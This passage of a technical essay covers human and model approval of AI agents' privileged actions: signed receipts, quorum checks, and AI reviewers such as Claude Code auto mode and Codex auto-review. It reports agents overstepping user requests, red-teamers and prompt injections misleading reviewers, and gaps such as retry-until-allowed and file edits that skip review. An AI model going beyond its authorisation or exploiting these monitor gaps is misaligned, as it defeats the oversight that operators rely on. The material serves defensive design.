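The provider can show O these details and attach the approved ones to the token, and the broker can compare them with the command. Whoever designs the fields determines how narrow the approval is. If the shop left out "concurrently", the token would cover both versions of the repair. RAR also doesn't make tokens single-use, so the broker has to add that rule.

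With CIBA and RAR, the broker receives the identity provider's statement that O approved. Schrock notes that RAR doesn't produce a named person's signature that others can later check without the provider. Relying on the provider's statement may be acceptable for moderate risks if the shop already trusts the provider with every staff login. For the administrator password, the shop can combine the methods, using CIBA to send the request to the phone, RAR to describe the action, and O's passkey to sign the hash. The provider can then check O's signature before it issues the token.

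All these arrangements depend on a correct description of the action. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes that the protected system provide it. When an agent attempts an operation that needs further approval, the system replies with a challenge for that operation. The agent's software takes the challenge to the authorisation server, which obtains the approval. This is attractive for the shop because a gateway in front of the database receives the actual command, whereas the broker otherwise starts from the agent's description of it.

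### The proposals of 2026

Schrock's receipts, HARP and Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) all have the approver's key sign data that includes the exact action or its hash. They differ in where the check takes place and how much they leave to the implementer.

| | Schrock | HARP Protocol | Ganesan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver signs | Hash of a record with the action's hash, policy, service, nonce and expiry | Decision with the action's hash, nonce and expiry | Hash of a record with the action, service, challenge, counter and wider mandate |
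| Approver's key | Preferably a passkey with PIN or biometric check | Signing key on a phone; set-up left open | Passkey, preferably tied to one device |
| Who checks it | Ideally the system that carries out the action | An enforcing program between agent and action | The service that the agent calls |
| Protection against reuse | Shared record of used approvals | List of used requests and nonces | Fresh challenge and rising counter |
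| What the approver sees | Description built from the signed action | No rules for the interface | Summary of the one action |

In the second layer of Ganesan's design, a person signs a mandate before the agent starts work. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the mandate expires, and which actions need fresh approval. The agent's routine calls then go through on the mandate alone. The mandate is a grant, and only the listed exceptions lead to an approval of one exact action. This reduces the number of prompts, but the shop has to remember to list index repairs as an exception. Ganesan also recommends that approvers use passkeys that stay on one device, because a passkey that synchronises between devices may also exist on the laptop where the agent runs.

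*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) mostly covers what happens while a request waits for a person. Once a request needs a person, a controller outside the agent puts the session into a pending state, blocks every further change to the objects it governs, and contacts a list of people in order. Sato contrasts HEM, which the agent cannot opt out of, with CHEQ, an earlier confirmation protocol in which the agent itself chooses to ask.

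HEM also lets people approve with constraints, redirect the agent, postpone the decision or end the session. O might say "yes, but only after midnight", and many real approvals are probably conditional like this. A signed hash of the agent's original proposal would not cover that condition, so the broker should write the time limit into a new action record and have O sign that. Otherwise, O's signature is on the unrestricted repair and the time limit is only in a note.

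All of these are early work. Schrock, Sato, Rosomakho and Hartman published individual Internet-Drafts, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has endorsed none of them. In August 2026, its tracker listed Schrock's draft as an individual document with no publication stream. That draft has since reached revision 12, and Sato's reached revision 07 in September. Authors label a draft "Standards Track" to show the status they hope it will reach. HARP Protocol uses the same label for version 0.2 of a specification it publishes on its website.

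None of them has had much testing either. Ganesan has not built a full implementation or run a user study. Schrock reports that an outside developer's verifier passed 164 test cases in July 2026, but the check that a broker would run before acting is newer. It has one reference program and 27 test cases, all from his own project. He has also proved in formal models that nobody can approve their own request or use an approval twice, but he warns that these proofs do not cover the WebAuthn internals or the code that reads the records. The shop could safely borrow the ideas, but it should not yet count on products from different makers working together.

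A good signature also gives little protection if a program can bypass the check. Schrock therefore distinguishes three kinds of system: those that verify approvals at the point of action, those with a gate in front, and those that only keep receipts for audit. The shop's broker is a gate in front. It stops a misled agent, but an insider who can change the broker's code could skip the check and use the password.

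### What was on the screen

O reads a description of the repair because O cannot read a hash, and the phone signs a hash that is supposed to stand for that description. If the description is wrong, because of a bug or because an intruder controls the approval app, O can give a valid signature for a repair O never meant to approve. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in his protocol. In earlier revisions of his draft, he claimed that a receipt proved the display was faithful. He withdrew the claim after Arun Thallapelly, who works on a related proposal, showed that nobody could verify it afterwards.

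WebAuthn doesn't close the gap. In the login flow W3C describes, the authenticator's own prompt shows the account and some information about the requesting website. O's phone might therefore ask for a fingerprint for "approvals.shop.example", while the details of the repair appear only in the web page or app behind the prompt. HARP Protocol lists a deceptive interface as a threat and relies on the hash to counter it, but leaves the interface out of scope. The hash helps only if a trustworthy app computes it from the same content it displays.

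Online payments have a partial solution in Secure Payment Confirmation, an extension of WebAuthn. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passkeys, explains that the browser draws the confirmation dialog and the authenticator signs the transaction details. A dishonest merchant's page then cannot easily show one amount and submit another. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is still a draft, and Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari. The shop can't use it for database commands because it handles payments, but the shop could apply the same principle by having software that neither the agent nor the broker controls display the command.

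Schrock suggests several ways to do this. The company can fix the display template in advance and include it in the policy that the approver's signature covers, so that nobody can change the wording unnoticed. For the most serious actions, a second device or an independent service can show the key details again. For example, O might see the database name and the exact command both in the approval app and in a message from the gateway in front of the database, so an intruder would have to falsify both. The approval app can also sign a statement of the text it displayed, which a checker compares with text rebuilt from the action. This still relies on the app and the phone, because no signature shows that the text reached the screen.

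### Whether the approver understood and chose freely

An accurate screen may not help much if it shows only `REINDEX TABLE orders`. A database owner probably knows what the command does, but a security officer covering at night may not. A plain statement of the consequences, such as "Customers cannot place orders until this finishes," is more useful. The shop should use fixed rules to generate these statements from the action's fields instead of letting the agent write them.

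Schrock lets the agent explain why it is asking. The agent picks a category, such as "irreversibility" or "uncertainty", and may add up to 280 characters of text. The app must show this as plain text, without links, and label it as an unverified claim. If several people must sign, they must all receive the same explanation so that no one can tell them different stories.

W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt. A fingerprint cannot show that O did either, or that O was free to refuse. A manager may have been standing over O and demanding that the site come back up. Schrock concedes that his receipts do not protect against a coerced approver. They put O's name on the decision, which could make matters worse for O if the log does not record the pressure. Schrock also has approvers sign their refusals. A signed refusal is good evidence that O objected,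 and the shop should make signing one as easy as approving.

Review time is a rough sign of whether anyone read the request. In Sato's invented example, a procurement agent sends an approver 47 requests in 90 minutes. After the fortieth approval, the system detects that the time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3, blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute rest. The idea is sensible because people do approve requests they have barely read, but a compulsory rest could delay an urgent repair during an outage. The shop could still approve the repair through its two-person security chain while O rests.

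The broker should measure review time from when the app displayed the description to when the approver signed, so the app should record both times. In Schrock's example, the system issues the request at 17:21:05 and the approver signs at 17:24:40, but most of that time may have passed before the approver noticed the message. If O signs a long command two seconds after it appears, that is strong evidence that O did not read it, unless O had already discussed it with the engineer. A gap of two minutes is much weaker evidence that O did read it, because O may have been doing something else.

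Schrock proposes a more direct test. With the approvers' consent, the company occasionally shows them a description that does not match the action and counts how many notice. The broker must discard any approval given in these tests.

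## What does an approval by a model rest on?

In the shop's owner chain, O can sign with a phone, but the verdict of the reviewing model, M, depends on the text the broker gives it, its instructions, and how reliably models of its kind handle such requests. How much a mistake by M matters depends on what the policy lets M do.

### Approving, refusing and deciding whom to ask

A model can have one of three roles in a policy: it may approve alone, it may only refuse, or it may decide whether the broker asks a person.

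If M is the only step in a chain, every harmful request it allows releases the password. The owner chain, O ∧ M, requires approval from both O and M, so adding M can't release anything that O would have stopped. If someone tricks M into allowing everything, the chain with only M releases the password to anyone who can send a request, while the owner chain still relies on O's judgement. M can also delay good repairs by wrongly refusing them in the owner chain, but the security staff can approve those repairs through their own chain.

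This argument relies on O reading requests as carefully as before. O may read them less carefully after seeing that M has approved them, so the protection M adds depends on whether O and M make the same mistakes.

The third role can be as risky as the first or nearly as safe as the second. Compare two policies:

M ∨ O

O ∧ (M ∨ A)

Under the first, the broker asks O only when M does not allow the request, so M can approve a request without any human. Under the second, O must always approve, and if M objects, the broker also asks A, from the security staff. At worst, a mistake by M then deprives the shop of a second opinion. A model that chooses whom to ask should only be able to add people to a fixed minimum.

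### What the deployed reviewers read

Several coding agents now come with a model reviewer, and in most of them, any action the reviewer allows runs without a person's approval.

Anthropic, an AI company, calls its version auto mode. It is part of the coding agent Claude Code and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Almost every other action, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a separate model call that decides whether to block it.

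The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue its way to an approval. It also withholds the outputs of tools, because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent found the name in a query or invented it. When Anthropic included the prose and the outputs, the classifier did worse on a test of overstepping agents. Given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

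The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip this slower reasoning.

A user's clear request can override many of the classifier's block rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes hard denials, which the classifier is designed never to lift, for some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. With a hard denial, the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, but it still has to recognise the action as a leak. According to the same announcement, the classifier now also receives some facts about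 its surroundings, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Its reviewer runs only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only tools, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its reviewer much of what Anthropic withholds from its own. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job name came from, but an instruction planted in a tool's output can also reach it.

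The code editor Cursor uses a small model that can open and search files. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it needs to do this because the safety of a command such as `python script.py` depends on what the script contains.

M needs facts to judge the shop's repair, such as whether the index is really damaged and whether a colleague has started a restore. The broker could get these facts directly from the database and pass them to M in fixed fields. M would then have the context that Anthropic's classifier lacks, without reading text that the agent selected.

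### Measured error rates

Anthropic published its first figures on the classifier in March 2026. It tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
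|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, about 810 in every 10,000 calls, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. This is probably a sensible tradeoff for a coding assistant that makes hundreds of calls a day, but the shop's agents should rarely ask for the administrator password. With 20 requests a month, an 8.5% false alarm rate would mean fewer than two wrong refusals a month, so M could run with the cautious setting and no second stage. The true rate might be higher, since requests for a privileged credential look more alarming than ordinary calls.

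The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the shop's policy, O gives consent separately for one exact command, so M only has to compare that command with the repair. This seems easier than inferring consent from a conversation.

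In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%) in a study that also tested how often people catch them. These commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous, whereas the 52 earlier actions came from agents that were trying to help, so the 11% miss rate is not evidence that auto mode has improved since March.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

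OpenAI's figures are in the same range. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included attempts to delete or tamper with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. But for a database password, deletion and tampering are the categories that matter most. Gomes and McPeak started from 6,122 labelled examples and say that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. They give no miss rate, so the 4% is little evidence of safety.

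Red-teamers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. Their attacks on Anthropic's classifier led to fixes that lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 of the red-teamers' prompt injection attempts failed.

### A miss rate of 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and found that it let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what was requested. They wrote 128 everyday operations requests, such as deleting old code branches, canceling stale jobs, restarting unhealthy services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might affect and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorized the agent to touch. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 went beyond the request,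 and auto mode allowed 115 of those.

This is so far from 17% for two main reasons. First, the classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. In the test environment, some of those files held the state of the system. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored objects, it edited the list of objects instead, and auto mode treated this as routine coding. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

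Second, the test deliberately pairs permitted targets with forbidden ones. A request to cancel a stale job might cover `job-dev-4812-a` but not its neighbour `job-dev-4812-s`. The command to cancel either one looks routine, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool outputs that might show who owns each job. Among the harmful actions it did review, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed, so making it stricter would not have solved the problem. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to signs that a command is broad, such as a long list of targets, instead of checking each target against the user's request.

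They stress that their rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's 17% describes accidents in ordinary work, while their test concentrates on actions near the limit of what the user authorised. Their study covers only one agent model and one version of auto mode from April 2026, with simulated tools and one run per request. A model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

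The first problem shouldn't arise at the shop if the agent can change the production database only through the broker. The second could arise if, for example, the engineer asks for "the orders table" to be fixed and the database also has a table called `orders_archive`, since M might accept a command for either. The engineer could enter the table's name in a field of the original request, and the broker could then compare it with the command by a fixed rule. M would then decide only the questions that need judgement.

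### Judging what a command does

Some commands don't contain enough information for any reviewer, however good, to judge them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary build files. Depending on a file in the project, it removes the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

To test this, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise,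 Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

With the report, the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous versions. When asked to predict the effects from the files, the model reduced harm as much as it did with the report but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The report did not make up for a weak reviewer. A less capable model blocked far fewer twins once it had the report, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

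Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this figure applies to Anthropic's design but not to its deployed classifier. They built both Caper and the benchmark on which it did best. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, for instance by writing a script that does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox.

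The shop could use the same method on its repair. The broker would restore last night's backup to an isolated server, run the command there, and report to M which tables changed, how many rows differ and how long the command blocked other work. This would especially help with "run repair.sh", where the command's text reveals almost nothing. The server must have no outside connections, because a trial run can't undo anything that leaves it, such as an email to a customer. A trial run also takes time, and the live table may differ from last night's copy.

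### The record of a model decision

When M allows the repair, the broker needs evidence that someone can examine later. A bare "allow" in a log isn't enough, because the same model may give a different answer under other instructions or with other inputs. A usable record could look like this:

```
{
  "action_hash": "H",
  "model": "name, exact version and settings",
  "instructions": "full text, or a hash and a stored copy",
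  "inputs": ["engineer's request", "command", "trial-run report"],
  "verdict": "allow",
  "reason": "rebuilds indexes on one table; no rows changed",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:02:11Z"
}
```

The action hash binds the verdict to one exact command, as in O's signature. Codex also ties a user's approval to one exact action. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again.

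The record needs the inputs, or a hash of each with a stored copy. A reviewer like Cursor's opens files on its own, and those files may have changed by the time anyone investigates, so the broker should store the contents as the reviewer read them. If M works in two stages, the record should include both answers, since a request that the first stage flagged and the second cleared deserves a closer look afterwards. The stated reason is useful for finding misunderstandings, but it is model-generated text and may not explain how the model reached its verdict.

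*Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, argues that nobody can replay an authorisation decision without a canonical form of the action and a complete record of what went into the decision. Replaying a fixed rule's decision gives the same answer, but replaying a model's may not, even with a complete record. Gomes and McPeak call these changes in the answer "flapping", and give the example of a case that is allowed in six of ten runs and blocked in the other four. They treat flapping as a sign that the instructions are unclear, and rewrite them until the answers stop changing.

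Flapping is also a security weakness if an agent may simply ask again. Suppose M allows a borderline request with probability 0.6 each time, independently. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

The broker can prevent this by storing each refusal with its action hash and refusing identical requests until a person intervenes. An agent could still make a trivial change to the command, so the broker should also limit the number of refused requests per task.

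A person's judgement can vary too, and O might refuse on Monday what O approved on Friday. But O's signature identifies someone who can explain the decision, learn from it and face consequences for it. The service that runs M can sign M's record with its own key, but that doesn't make anyone answerable for the verdict. The shop can partly fill this gap by recording who chose the model, who wrote its instructions and who added it to the policy. Those people are responsible for relying on M, although none of them looked at this repair.

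### Fixed rules against model judgement

If a model's verdict can vary and an attacker can mislead the model, the shop might prefer rules that don't use one. Uchibeke (2026) argues for such rules in *Before the Tool Call*, using the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking each tool call against fixed rules before it runs.

The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and the limits on it, such as payments of up to $5,000 each. When the agent attempts a call, a program outside the model checks that the passport is active, that it covers this kind of action, and that a policy for the action exists. It then compares the details of the call with the limits. If any check fails, the program refuses the call, and it signs a record of every decision. The rules only compare values and check whether items are on lists, so the same inputs always give the same answer. In Uchibeke's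 measurements, the hosted version took a median of 53 milliseconds.

He tested the design in a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make forbidden transfers. At the easiest level, with a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, but none of the 879 attempts succeeded at the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that the transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the rules still blocked it.

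The contest supports a narrower claim than the two percentages suggest. Uchibeke describes the hardest level as a policy with no capabilities and a limit of $0, which almost guarantees a success rate of zero. The result shows that persuading the model did not get round the check, but not that a policy loose enough for a bank's daily work would also stop every bad transfer. Uchibeke gives no figure for legitimate requests refused. Participants chose their own level, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. Still, the conversation can't influence a rule that doesn't take it as input, and Kodathala's gateway tests are consistent with this.

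The objection to fixed rules is that they can't account for intent. Uchibeke concedes that his system doesn't stop a permitted action with unintended side effects, and that it checks each call separately, so several small transfers could add up to a forbidden sum. He plans to add running totals in the next version. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer makes the opposite compromise, giving up predictability to handle cases that no rule covers. A rule could allow the shop's agent to rebuild indexes on the orders table at night. It would still allow the rebuild if tonight's engineer had asked only for a diagnosis, or if the agent was rebuilding the same index for the fifth time because it had misread an error.

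Rules based on a command's text also miss the kind of danger that Wu and colleagues found models miss. Harm still occurred in 69.6% of their dangerous tasks under CARE, a checker that relies mainly on fixed patterns and passes unclear cases to a model. That is slightly more than under auto mode.

The two methods can be combined if the rules are applied first and the model can only narrow what they permit. If F means "the fixed rules permit this command", the owner chain becomes F ∧ O ∧ M. The rules can exclude whole classes of command, such as dropping a table, and the model can check the remaining commands for unusual cases. The security chain also needs F, because otherwise it could approve commands that the rules forbid.

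Claude Code applies its checks in a similar order. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that fixed deny rules take effect before the classifier and apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. An organisation can also write prohibitions into the classifier's instructions, but Anthropic warns that these "soft" denials aren't a firm boundary, because a developer's allow entry can override them. The shop should therefore put its ban on dropping tables in the broker's fixed rules, not just in M's instructions, where M would weigh it along with everything else.

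Both companies advise against relying on the model alone where mistakes could do serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and OpenAI says its reviewer is not a deterministic guarantee. For the administrator password, this means M can refuse a request but can't approve one alone. Letting M approve read-only commands without O still seems reasonable if the data isn't sensitive and the broker uses a read-only account.

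## How is a two-person quorum checked?

In the shop's security chain, which involves no model, the broker may use the administrator password if any two of the three security staff, A, B and C, approve the repair. Each approver signs the exact command on a phone. The broker can check each signature separately, but it must also check them together, because two valid signatures can come from the same person or cover different commands.

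In *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, Schrock (2026) describes such a check in detail, building on his receipts for single approvals. EP-QUORUM is an individual draft from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and has no standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Revision 04 dates from September 2026, and nobody outside the project has produced an independent implementation. The project has three checking programs, in JavaScript, Python and Go, which are meant to agree on every test case. Because they share one repository, Schrock treats their agreement only as a test of consistency.

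### The ten checks

In Schrock's format, the shop's quorum looks like this:

```
{
  "mode": "threshold",
  "required": 2,
  "approvers": [
    {"role": "security", "approver": "A"},
    {"role": "security", "approver": "B"},
    {"role": "security", "approver": "C"}
  ],
  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 900
}
```

The last line allows 15 minutes between the first approval and any later one. The broker makes ten checks in order and refuses at the first failure:

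1. **The policy is well formed.** It names a known mode, requires at least one approval and lists at least one eligible person. Otherwise, a policy that required zero approvals would be satisfied before anyone had answered.
2. **Every signature is valid.** This excludes forged approvals and approvals from a phone that did not ask for a fingerprint or PIN.
3. **Every approval has the same action hash.** Otherwise, A could approve the rebuild that lets customers keep ordering, B could approve the version that blocks them, and the broker would count two approvals for a command that only one of them had accepted.
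4. **Every approver is on the list, in the role they signed under.** This excludes O, who has a registered key and can sign correctly but does not belong to the security staff.
5. **The approvers are different people, and none of them is the requester.** This excludes A approving twice, and a requester approving their own request.
6. **The keys are different.** This excludes one phone registered under two names, which would pass check 5.
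7. **There are enough approvals.** This excludes a partial quorum. A's approval alone does not give the agent even part of what it asked for.
8. **The approvals follow the policy's order, if it has one.** This excludes a final decision that came before the review it was supposed to rest on.
9. **Each approval is correctly linked to the one before it, if the policy requires links.** This excludes a second approval that does not depend on the first.
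10. **The approvals fall within the time window.** This excludes a quorum that A began on Monday and an intruder completed on Thursday with B's stolen phone and PIN.

Under check 2, one invalid signature fails the whole set, even if two good approvals remain, so the service that collects approvals tests each one on arrival and discards any that fails. These tests don't compare keys, so they would miss the phone with two names. The program that carries out the action must therefore run all ten checks itself, and it should do so anyway in case an intruder controls the collecting service.

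In the shop, the part of the broker that delivers the password should make these final checks. An intruder who takes over the part that decides then can't forge approvals, because the part that delivers the password checks every signature against the approvers' keys. It must also get the policy, the action's hash and the list of keys from sources it trusts, not from the message that brings the approvals, because a forger could attach a policy that requires only one approval.

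Kumaresan's *counter-sign* (2026), another individual draft, leaves more room for that mistake. The agent signs a request that lists the permitted approvers and the number required, and the procedure for resolving the request doesn't compare these with the company's own policy. The shop would have to add that check, because a misled agent could ask for a quorum of one.

Check 5 may not be enough when an agent makes the request. In Schrock's example, the agent is the requester on record, so comparing names stops the agent from approving the request but doesn't stop the engineer who assigned the agent. If A is on call tonight and assigns the agent, A could supply one of the two approvals for A's own request. The shop should also bar whoever assigned the agent from approving the request.

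### One valid quorum and three false ones

Suppose the broker receives these sets of approvals for the index repair, all with valid signatures and the right action hash:

| Approvals | Result |
|---|---|
| A, issued at 14:02, and C, issued at 14:06, on separate phones | Satisfied |
| A and O | Refused at check 4: O is not on the list |
| A and B, signed with the same phone | Refused at check 6: one key under two names |
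| A, issued at 14:02, and B, issued at 14:20 | Refused at check 10: more than 15 minutes apart |

A and B may share a phone without any bad intent. For example, B may have joined the team without a work phone, and an administrator may have registered A's phone under both names to finish a test. The July revision of the draft *EP Multi-Party Quorum* (Schrock, 2026) required different keys only if the policy also required different people. Since September, the draft has required different keys in all cases.

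In the last row, C did not answer, and the broker asked B at 14:20. A has to approve again. The check compares when the broker issued each request, not when people signed. If the broker had sent all three requests at 14:02, B's approval would have passed this check whenever B signed. The shop therefore also has to enforce each request's expiry time, using a clock it trusts.

A false quorum can also combine approvals from two attempts. Suppose A approves the repair at 14:02 but C refuses, so the agent asks again at 14:10, and this time B approves. The shop's short action record gives both attempts the same hash, and the two approvals are only eight minutes apart. None of the ten checks covers this case, but Schrock's design for receipts does. A component that the broker trusts must issue a separate random value for each attempt, and every approver signs that value. A's approval from the first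 attempt then doesn't match B's from the second.

### Approval in any order or in sequence

The shop's policy uses threshold mode, in which any two people on the list can approve, in any order. In ordered mode, people must approve in the order they are listed. If the shop kept the list A, B, C and still required two approvals, A would have to approve first and B second. Approvals from A and C, or from B and C, would no longer be enough, and the shop could not reach a quorum while A was asleep.

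Ordered mode suits decisions where the second approver relies on the first. A database administrator could confirm that the command only rebuilds an index, and the head of security could then decide whether tonight is a good time. Ordered mode also helps when one approver doesn't know enough to judge every detail. Rivas gives this lack of knowledge as a reason to have different departments approve.

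In plain ordered mode, the broker checks each person's place in the sequence and whether the issue times increase. This is weak evidence of who signed first, because the collecting service writes those times. A policy can therefore require linked approvals, in which the second signature depends on the first.

In the July revision, the record that B signed included a hash of the record that A was supposed to sign, and Schrock wrongly claimed that B's signature therefore proved that B had signed after A. A's record exists before A signs it, so the collecting service could prepare both records in advance and get B's signature first and A's later. It could then present them in the order the policy required, with every signature and hash correct.

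Revision 04 has B sign a hash of A's completed approval, including the signature:

old link = hash(A's record)

new link = hash(A's record, A's signature)

Nobody can compute the new link until A has signed, so B's signature must come after A's. The link doesn't prove what time either of them signed, or that B looked at A's approval. Old approvals can't be converted by adding the new link, because the approvers' signatures wouldn't cover it.

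The July test cases could not expose this flaw. They included an approval with a wrong link, but a quorum signed in reverse order had correct links. The September tests include approvals signed in reverse order. One of Schrock's earlier formal models showed that no person or key can fill two places in a quorum, and another covered a fixed quorum of two out of two, but he has not formally proved that the new link works.

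### Separate signatures and shared information

Each approver goes through the whole signing procedure separately, with a fresh challenge and a chance to refuse. Schrock allows no batch signatures or shared signing sessions. If A and C could approve in one session on A's laptop, the broker would have little evidence that each had made a separate decision.

It is less clear whether the second approver should know what the first decided. For high-value ordered policies, Schrock recommends showing each later approver the earlier decisions. One reason is that a dishonest collecting service could describe the repair to A as routine and to C as an emergency, and both signatures would still be valid. Another is that the head of security in the example above can't make much use of the administrator's review without seeing it.

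The argument against showing earlier decisions is that the second approver may just agree. Schrock himself warns that adding approvers can spread responsibility until none of them feels that their decision matters. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions a pilot in which a model reviewed work in several stages, and the later stages, which could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them. This is weak evidence about people, since it comes from a small test of models that Song ran himself and that has not been peer reviewed.

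Under the shop's two-of-three rule, it seems better to hide A's approval from C until C has answered, because the shop wants two separate judgements. The broker can still compare the signed records to see whether A and C received the same description. Objections should be visible to everyone, because if B refuses on the grounds that a colleague is restoring the table, A and C need to know before they decide.

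The two drafts differ on whether B's refusal ends the request. Under Kumaresan's rules, a single refusal is final, however many people have already approved. Schrock is less clear. He says a signed refusal is final, but also that whoever relies on the quorum can weigh a dissent against the approvals. None of his ten checks covers refusals, so the shop would have to add any veto itself.

### Shares of a secret compared with approvals

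Some systems protect a password by splitting it into shares and giving them to different people. Suppose *s* is the password written as a number, *p* is a prime larger than *s*, and *a* is a random number below *p*. The software calculates

f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

and gives f(1) to A, f(2) to B and f(3) to C. One share reveals nothing about *s*, but any two are enough to recover it. For example, A's and B's shares give

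s = 2f(1) − f(2) (mod p).

This resembles a two-person rule, but recovering the password shows only that someone combined two shares. A may have lent B a share last year, or a backup program may have copied both. The shares also aren't tied to the index repair, so the same two would recover the password for someone who wanted to delete the orders table. Whoever recovers the password can also keep it and reuse it.

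Schrock therefore says that recovering a secret from shares doesn't count as approval under EP-QUORUM unless each holder separately signs the action. The shop could both split the password, to protect a stored copy from a thief who finds one share, and require signed approvals, to control when the broker may use the password.

### Why a second agent is not a second person

Turnkey describes a system in which two AI agents must approve before a payment card is released. The payment agent prepares the request, and its submission counts as one approval. The browser agent checks that the web domain in the request matches the site where it is shopping before giving the second approval. A hijacked payment agent can't get the card on its own, and the browser agent never sees the card details.

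This is a useful safeguard, but it isn't a two-person rule. The requester supplies one of the two approvals, and a single engineer may have started both agents and written their instructions. That engineer could then get the card by making both agents approve.

Schrock's checks might not reveal that the approvers were agents. Two agents with different names and keys could pass checks 5 and 6 if someone had registered them as approvers. Requiring a fingerprint or PIN helps, but the company also needs to confirm at registration that the key is in a real device, not in software that imitates one.

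Two models may also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each question. If *r* is the average correlation between the models' errors, then *k* models provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

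independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two models would be worth about 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

People aren't completely independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, roughly twice as many as the models'. All of his tests used classification or preference questions, so the correlation could differ for decisions about database commands.

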